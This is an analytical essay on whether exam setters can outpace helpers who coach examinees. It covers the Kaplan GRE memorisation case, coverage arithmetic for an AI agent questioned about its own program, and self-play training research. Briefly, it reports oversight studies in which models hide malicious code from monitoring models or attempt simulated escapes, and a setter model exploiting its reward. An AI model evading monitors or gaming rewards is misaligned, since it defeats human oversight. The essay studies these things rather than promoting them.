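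Four Kaplan employees took the exam in August, but after the switch their knowledge of the questions was out of date. Between late October and early December, eighteen more employees took the exam and reported what they remembered. From their reports, Kaplan compiled a list of about 200 questions then in use, or about eleven new questions per person. The adaptive design may even have helped Kaplan, because people of similar ability tend to get questions of similar difficulty.

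Cheating might have taken less effort. According to *ETS and Test Cheating*, by FairTest, a group that campaigns against the misuse of tests, Cole later admitted under oath that one or two good memorisers could have given the next person a substantial advantage.

Kaplan gave the list to ETS and demanded that it stop the exam. ETS suspended the exam for the last week of December 1994 and then offered it for only two or three weeks in most months until August 1995. It began to rotate its question pools, produced new ones faster, and studied how much an examinee gains from knowing questions in advance. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999* (1995) reported that ETS also promised hundreds of additional questions. ETS sued Kaplan for copyright infringement. *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* (Viadero, 1998) reported that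 Kaplan paid $150,000 and agreed not to memorise and reproduce ETS's questions again.

Rotating question pools makes a copied list less useful. If ETS picks one of ten separate pools at random for each sitting, a list from one pool helps only one examinee in ten. Copying all ten takes at least ten times as many sittings, and shorter testing periods leave less time to use the list before it expires. A helper that can send enough people to the test can still get around these measures.

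An earlier incident at ETS shows why fresh questions alone may not be enough. In October 1993, ETS tried out a new type of question on the GRE. A Kaplan employee found a strategy for answering these questions without the problem-solving skills they were supposed to test. ETS withdrew the whole series after Kaplan explained the strategy. New questions of the same type would not have solved the problem, because the strategy would have worked on them too.

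### Rehearsing with AI

Students can now get a language model to play the examiner. Brownlie, in *Oral exams are making a comeback to stop AI cheating*, warns that a student could use AI to rehearse and remember convincing answers, but gives no figures for how often this works. At Bar-Ilan, students examined later did no better than those examined earlier, even though topics repeated, but nobody recorded how the students had prepared.

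Brownlie also describes Norwegian research on school oral exams in which the same examiners asked some students fewer than ten questions and others nearly 50. If a student's rehearsed answers cover 90% of possible questions, the student will be prepared for all of ten independent questions 35% of the time, but for all of fifty only 0.5% of the time. Brownlie recommends telling students in advance what types of questions to expect, to make oral exams fairer. This would probably help nervous students, but it would also give a helper a starting point for predicting the questions.

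A university could test what rehearsal achieves by giving a randomly chosen half of a class a model's predicted questions and answers, while the other half spends the same time studying the work in another way. The examiner would then ask both groups some questions the model had predicted and some it hadn't, to tell memorised answers from real learning.

### Topics, wording and answers

In most of these cases, people predicted the topics without much effort. Anyone who claims to have eaten lunch in a restaurant expects questions about the lunch, and most of the simulators covered the majority of legal issues after reading little more than an opening statement. An examiner that relies on a surprising topic is therefore taking a risk, especially when the submission limits the topics it can ask about.

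Only Kaplan could get the exact wording of the questions, and only because ETS reused them. The wording was valuable there because a test question with fixed wording has a fixed answer, which an examinee can memorise. In a conversation, a helper doesn't need the exact wording.

The lawyers and the liars were most vulnerable when the topic was familiar but the question required an answer they hadn't prepared. The simulators' coverage fell by about a third or more when a question had to address a whole issue rather than some aspect of it. The liars knew the interviewer would ask about the restaurant, but they hadn't agreed on which table to say they had sat at. The hospital's examiner should therefore ask about obvious parts of the program, but choose questions whose answers depend on a detail, such as which two nurses are away in the same week.

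But a question about a detail works against a helper only if the helper can't supply that detail. The liars found it hard to agree on their seats because no document recorded them, whereas the helper has the whole rota program and can work out many details in advance. The campus experiment also suggests that people who did the work will find detailed questions harder, so the examiner should try such questions on agents that understand their programs before using them to fail anyone.

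## Does making new questions get easier faster than predicting them?

An examiner only has to write the questions it asks, while a helper has to prepare for many questions that never come up. This looks like a lasting advantage for the examiner. Better AI might increase it by making new questions easier to invent, but it also makes questions easier to predict and answers easier to write. The examiner's future advantage therefore depends largely on whether inventing questions gets easier faster than predicting and answering them.

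### Three questions against 32,000 answers

Suppose the hospital's question generator has M = 40,000 equally likely classes of question about the rota program, and the helper wants a coverage of C = 80%. The helper needs to write C × M = 32,000 answers, while the examiner writes three questions. If the examiner finds a way to double M, the helper needs 64,000 answers for the same coverage, and the examiner still writes three questions.

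Even at a ratio of more than 10,000 to one, the helper's work would cost only about $960 if each answer and each run of the generator cost one cent (an illustrative figure). The 32,000 answers would cost $320. The helper would also have to run the generator about 64,000 times to find 80% of the classes, by the earlier formula for N runs, and this would cost about $640.

With 80% coverage, the agent has a 51% chance of having all three answers. To raise this chance to 90%, the helper needs 96.5% coverage. The extra answers cost only $66, but the remaining classes are harder to find, and the extra runs cost about $700, bringing the total to about $1,730. This is probably too much for one ward's rota program, but a contract to write programs for a hundred hospitals could easily justify it. If M doubles every year while the price of AI work halves, the helper's bill stays the same.

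So cost alone may not stop the helper, but the agent also has to carry the answers and use them. If it has room for only 5,000, as in the earlier example, its coverage is 12.5% and its chance of having all three answers is 0.2%. An agent that can search files can bring the whole package, but it then has to pick the right answer from thousands of similar ones, and an answer about the wrong pair of nurses is usually wrong. For a package of this size, the hospital's rules about files probably matter more than the helper's budget.

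### Which new questions are usable

The examiner can't increase M just by asking a model for more questions, because the questions also have to be usable. A usable question has to be about the submission, which rules out asking who wrote the first computerised nurse rota. The examiner must be able to grade the answer, which is difficult for "is this the fairest possible rota?" Someone who did the work should also be able to answer the question, and hardly anyone who wrote the program could say from memory how many times line 40 runs in a typical week.

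A new question may also belong to an old class, since one short procedure can answer questions about any nurse's absence on any night.

Obscure questions are the easiest way to make M larger, and they produce false fails. To see how this affects the contest, let *u* be the probability that an agent with understanding gets a question wrong. As before, *d* is the probability that an agent without understanding gets it wrong when it has no prepared answer. If prepared answers always pass, a coached agent gets a question wrong with probability (1 − C)d. It therefore does as well as the agent with understanding once

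C = 1 − u/d

and the helper needs M(1 − u/d) answers to get there. The table shows three invented sets of questions, with *d* at 90%. The false-fail rate is for an exam of three questions in which every answer must be correct.

| Questions | Classes (M) | Mistakes with understanding (*u*) | False fails | Coverage the helper needs | Answers the helper needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central ones only | 2,000 | 5% | 14% | 94% | 1,900 |
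| Many obscure ones | 40,000 | 25% | 58% | 72% | 28,900 |
| Mostly very obscure ones | 100,000 | 70% | 97% | 22% | 22,200 |

From the first set to the second, the number of classes grows twentyfold and the helper's work grows about fifteenfold, so the examiner still gains. From the second to the third, the number of classes grows by 60,000, but the helper needs fewer answers because the questions have become so hard that a coached agent no longer has to do well to match one that understands its program.

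The examiner can reduce false fails by asking more questions and allowing more mistakes. If it asks twenty questions from the second set and allows ten mistakes, an agent with understanding fails 0.4% of the time, and an uncoached agent without understanding passes less than once in 100,000 exams. But as with the restored copies, asking more questions doesn't help once the coached agent makes fewer mistakes than the agent with understanding. A larger M is useful only if it provides questions on which the coached agent makes more mistakes than the agent with understanding.

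### Questions that a computer can check

Stronger AI could increase the number of usable questions by inventing changes to a program and working out what they would do. The examiner's model could get an answer wrong, but a computer can often check it by running the changed program.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used this idea to train a language model without any human-written problems. One model both set coding problems and solved them. The problems were of three types, and an examiner could ask about the rota program in each of these ways:

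- Given a program and an input, predict the output. The earlier question about who will work on Friday night is of this type.
- Given a program and an output, find an input that produces it. The agent would have to think of leave requests that lead to a certain rota. Several answers may be right, and the examiner can check any of them by running the program.
- Given some inputs and outputs, write a program that fits them. The hospital could secretly change one rule, show the agent a few of the resulting rotas, and ask it to write the new rule. It could then test that rule on weeks the agent hasn't seen.

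Before using a problem, the system ran the program to check that it produced an output without errors. It also rejected programs that used certain risky software packages, and ran each program twice to check that the output stayed the same. A rota program that swaps shifts at random would fail this last check unless the hospital first made it use the same random numbers in every run.

Checks like these let an examiner use far more questions without writing an answer key by hand. They can't establish that a question is relevant, or that a person could answer it without a computer. They also don't show how many different answers a helper needs, since an agent that can follow the program can handle any week of leave requests. The third type probably adds more new classes, because each secret change to a rule raises a different problem. But a helper can also invent rule changes and confirm its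 answers with the same computer checks.

### Better packages

The helper's preparation may also improve in ways that don't require more answers. A stronger model could predict more accurately which classes will come up, or write an explanation that covers hundreds of them. A stronger examinee could also make better use of this preparation.

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Which Questions Improve Learning the Most?*, give some idea of how much different kinds of preparation help. They had a language model take the exams at the end of textbook chapters in five subjects. Instead of the chapter, the model received a set of questions and answers, with one question for each section. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, played every role.

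Without any material, the simulated student scored 23.9 out of 100. With questions from a model asked only to help a student understand the chapter, it scored 44.5. The researchers then trained the question writer to predict the exam, using real exam questions from earlier chapters, but the student did no better, scoring 44.0. Finally, they trained the question writer on its own questions that had raised scores in simulated exams, and the student scored 55.1.

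In this experiment, useful content helped more than trying to guess the questions, but the attempt at guessing was weak because a small model learned from only 20 chapters per subject and wrote one question per section. A strong helper with thousands of runs could do much better. The results varied widely between subjects. The best method raised the score from 0.3 to 58.2 in economics, but only from 61.2 to 64.9 in sociology, because the simulated student had already learned much of the material. The hospital's agent would start with more than this student did, since it keeps its program during the exam.

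If packages improve mainly because their explanations get better, the helper's progress isn't entirely bad for the examiner, since an agent that can work out new answers from an explanation may deserve to pass.

### When one model sets problems for another

Absolute Zero is an example of self-play, in which a model improves by practising against itself or a copy. A setter writes problems and a solver tries to solve them. Such systems can show whether the setter keeps finding new and harder questions as the solver gets better.

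*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) started with two copies of one model, a setter that wrote maths problems and a solver that answered them. No program checked the answers, so the solver's most common answer in ten attempts became the answer key for each problem. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gave the setter a document that the solver couldn't see, and the setter took both the problem and its answer from that document.

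| System | What the setter sees | Where the answer key comes from | What happened during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Some of its own earlier problems, with an instruction to write something different | Running the program | Problems got harder |
| R-Zero | A general instruction to write a new, difficult maths problem | The solver's most common answer | Problems got harder, answer keys got worse, and the solver eventually declined |
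| SPICE | A document hidden from the solver | The document | Problems got harder until training ended |

In all three systems, the setter received the highest reward for problems that the solver solved only some of the time, so it had to write harder problems whenever the solver improved.

R-Zero shows how harder questions can undermine grading. Huang and colleagues gave the solver from the end of the first round of training 200 problems from each of the first three rounds. Its accuracy fell from 59% on the first set to 47% on the third, so the problems had become harder. But the accuracy of the answer keys, as judged by GPT-4o, also fell, from 79% to 63%. If an examiner used these keys in a three-question exam, someone who always gave the correct answer would fail 51% of the time with the first set and 75% of the time with the third.

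An examiner with a strong model should do better than this, because R-Zero kept only problems to which the solver gave conflicting answers, with between three and seven of its ten answers matching. Still, an examiner that looks for questions at the limit of its own ability will run into the same difficulty. The difficulty seems to be worse when one model both sets and solves the problems. When Huang and colleagues tried this, the answer keys were less accurate in every round. They suspect that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself.

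R-Zero's solvers also stopped improving. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), peaked after one round, and the largest, with 4 billion, after three. Wrong answer keys don't fully explain the decline. The smallest model began to decline when about 71% of its keys were correct, while the largest was still improving at 49%. The researchers suggest that training on a model's own output may also have reduced the variety of what it wrote.

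Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, found a similar loss of variety in Absolute Zero. The problems became harder, but the model's word choice became less random. Randomness fell less in the setter than in the solver. If an examiner's generator changed in the same way, a helper with a copy of it could probably predict its questions more easily, even though each question would be harder to answer.

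### Does the setter keep up?

Liu and colleagues blame such stalls partly on "information symmetry", meaning that setter and solver know the same things. Their hidden documents helped one 4-billion-parameter model, which averaged 43.9% with them and 40.7% without.

They also give an example of a setter getting more out of the same text. The setter first used a passage about the solar system to ask for the diameter of the Moon. Later in training, it used the same passage to ask how far an alien civilisation must be from its star if its moon exactly covers the star during an eclipse. An examiner can similarly ask what a line of the rota program does, or what would have to change if the hospital switched to twelve-hour shifts.

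But the helper has read the program too, so the hospital's examiner has no hidden document apart from private data such as last year's leave requests. The closest comparison is therefore self-play without documents, where progress tends to stall sooner.

SPICE also allows a rough comparison of how fast the setter and solver improved. The researchers kept the solver from step 200 of training and gave it problems from successively later versions of the setter, and its success rate fell from 55% to 35%. When they instead kept the setter from step 200 and tested later solvers on its problems, the success rate rose from 55% to 85%. Measured by odds, the solver improved faster, because its progress multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 4.6, while the setter's progress divided them by about 2.3.

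However, the setter earned the most when the solver succeeded half the time, which discouraged it from writing the hardest problems it could. The comparison also stops at step 640, and a longer run might have turned out differently.

Much of the work in 2026 tries to keep setters from stalling. *Absolute Zero* and its successors had already told setters to avoid repetition, but *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a "diversity illusion", in which new problems look different but keep testing the same few skills. This happens partly because many systems compare a problem only with others from the same batch, so an old idea can return in a later batch. The proposed remedy includes a lasting memory of past problems. An examiner with the same weakness could keep producing new questions without adding new classes of question.

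Greater variety seems to help the solver. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that R-Zero's setters stagnated early, and that keeping their problems varied improved an 8-billion-parameter solver by 4.4 points on average. *Dr. Zero* (2026), like SPICE, relies on outside information, which its model finds by searching.

Quality control matters as well. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), the model has a third role as a guide, which scores each new problem for clarity and for relevance to a harder problem that the solver hasn't solved yet. When the researchers stopped training the setter, the solver soon mastered all the setter's problems. When the solver's answers became too uniform, the setter had too little to learn from. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) mentions one study that traced a stall to a setter exploiting its reward,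 and another in which the filter for new problems mattered more for stability than how the setter earned its reward.

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, treat theorems as points in a network and prove that the number of proved theorems can grow exponentially if the network is well connected. In practice, setters tend to drift towards artificially complicated theorems of little importance, so Chen and Li designed an improved method. An examiner would have the same problem if its generator produced thousands of valid questions about absurd combinations of absences, but few that reveal whether the agent understands the program.

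### Why training a solver is different

A good training problem can be a bad exam question. Suppose agents with understanding and agents without it both get a question right half the time. R-Zero would give its setter the highest possible reward for this question, but an examiner would learn nothing from the answer. A question that 95% of agents with understanding and 5% of the others get right would be excellent for an examiner. But if the solver in training already has the understanding, the setter would earn only a tenth of the maximum reward, because the solver rarely fails.

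The setter also observes one solver thousands of times and adjusts to it. An examiner may meet an agent for only one exam and doesn't know in advance what the agent finds hard. These systems have no helper, and their solver gets better at solving problems in general, whereas a coached agent may only have received answers. So a solver that overtakes its setter doesn't show that a package could do the same.

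Wrong answer keys are also a bigger problem in an exam than in training. A training system can still improve when some keys are wrong, as R-Zero did for several rounds, but in an exam one wrong key can fail an agent that understands its program.

### How the capability gap affects the result

Self-play shows how setters develop, but it is also useful to know how an examiner's chance of success depends on its opponent's strength. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using four games in which one model, the Guard, tries to catch or control another, the Houdini. In one game, the Houdini hides a malicious function in a program and the Guard looks for it. In another, Mafia, the Guards try to work out which player is secretly eliminating the others.

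The researchers gave each model a rating for each role, using the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent wins 50% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. But these ratings are for one role in one game. Two models of equal general ability can have different ratings, because a game may favour one side.

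The effect of general ability, which the researchers measured using public chatbot rankings, also differed between games. In the game with malicious code, the Guards started with an advantage, but the Houdinis gained more from greater ability. In Mafia, the Guards gained more. In a debate game, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no more successful at misleading them.

An exam would have its own starting advantage and its own rates of improvement. Suppose the two sides always have equal general ability, but the examiner's exam rating starts 200 points higher. Every 100 points of general ability then add 50 points to the examiner's rating and 90 to the helper's. At first, the examiner wins 76% of the time. After both sides have gained 500 points of general ability, it wins 50% of the time, and after another 500, only 24%. With the rates reversed, the examiner's advantage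 would keep growing. So under this model, equally capable sides are evenly matched only if the exam favours neither.

Ratings can also level off. Engels and colleagues give the example of two superintelligent players of noughts and crosses, who always draw. The same may happen with a short rota program. Once both sides can find every usable question about it, further progress changes little, and the result depends on how many answers the agent can carry.

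The malicious code also shows that we can't always tell from an overall rating what has improved. Stronger models were more likely to write malicious functions that worked, but the working ones were no harder for Guards to spot. Similarly, a stronger helper might write more correct answers without getting better at predicting questions.

None of the four games was an exam about a submission, and most of the models dated from 2024 or earlier. The researchers also calculated what would happen if a trusted model supervised a slightly stronger one, which then supervised a stronger one still. With a total gap of 400 points, the whole chain's success rate ranged from 9.4% in a simulated escape attempt to 51.7% in the debate game, where a judge who guesses is right half the time. These figures are for supervising stronger models, so they don't show what happens when the models are equally capable.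 An exam also involves an examinee, whose ability to use the package affects the result, and a two-player rating doesn't include that ability.

### Which growth rates matter

Suppose the agent can carry K explanations or answers, and each one lets it handle s classes of question. If these don't overlap and all M classes are equally likely, coverage is

C = K × s / M

up to a maximum of 100%. With 40,000 classes and 5,000 items that cover four classes each, coverage is 50%. If the next generation of models doubles M and changes nothing else, coverage falls to 25%. If the items also become good enough to cover twelve classes each, it rises to 75%.

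The examiner therefore benefits if the number of usable classes grows faster than K × s, as long as agents with understanding can still answer the new questions. The helper benefits if agents can carry more explanations, if each explanation covers more classes, or if the examiner can find new questions only by making them obscure. If some classes are much more common than others, the helper also benefits from better prediction.

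None of these studies measures both sides' growth on the same exam. SPICE comes closest, but its solver had no package and its setter didn't have to distinguish understanding from preparation. Researchers could measure both by giving the same 50 programs to pairs of equally strong models from 2024, 2025 and 2026. In each pair, one model would write questions and the other would prepare a fixed-size package for the same weak agent. The researchers would also test the questions on people or agents known to understand the programs, and discard any question that too many of them got wrong. If coverage fell from one generation to the next while the false-fail rate stayed the same, making new questions would be getting easier faster than predicting them.
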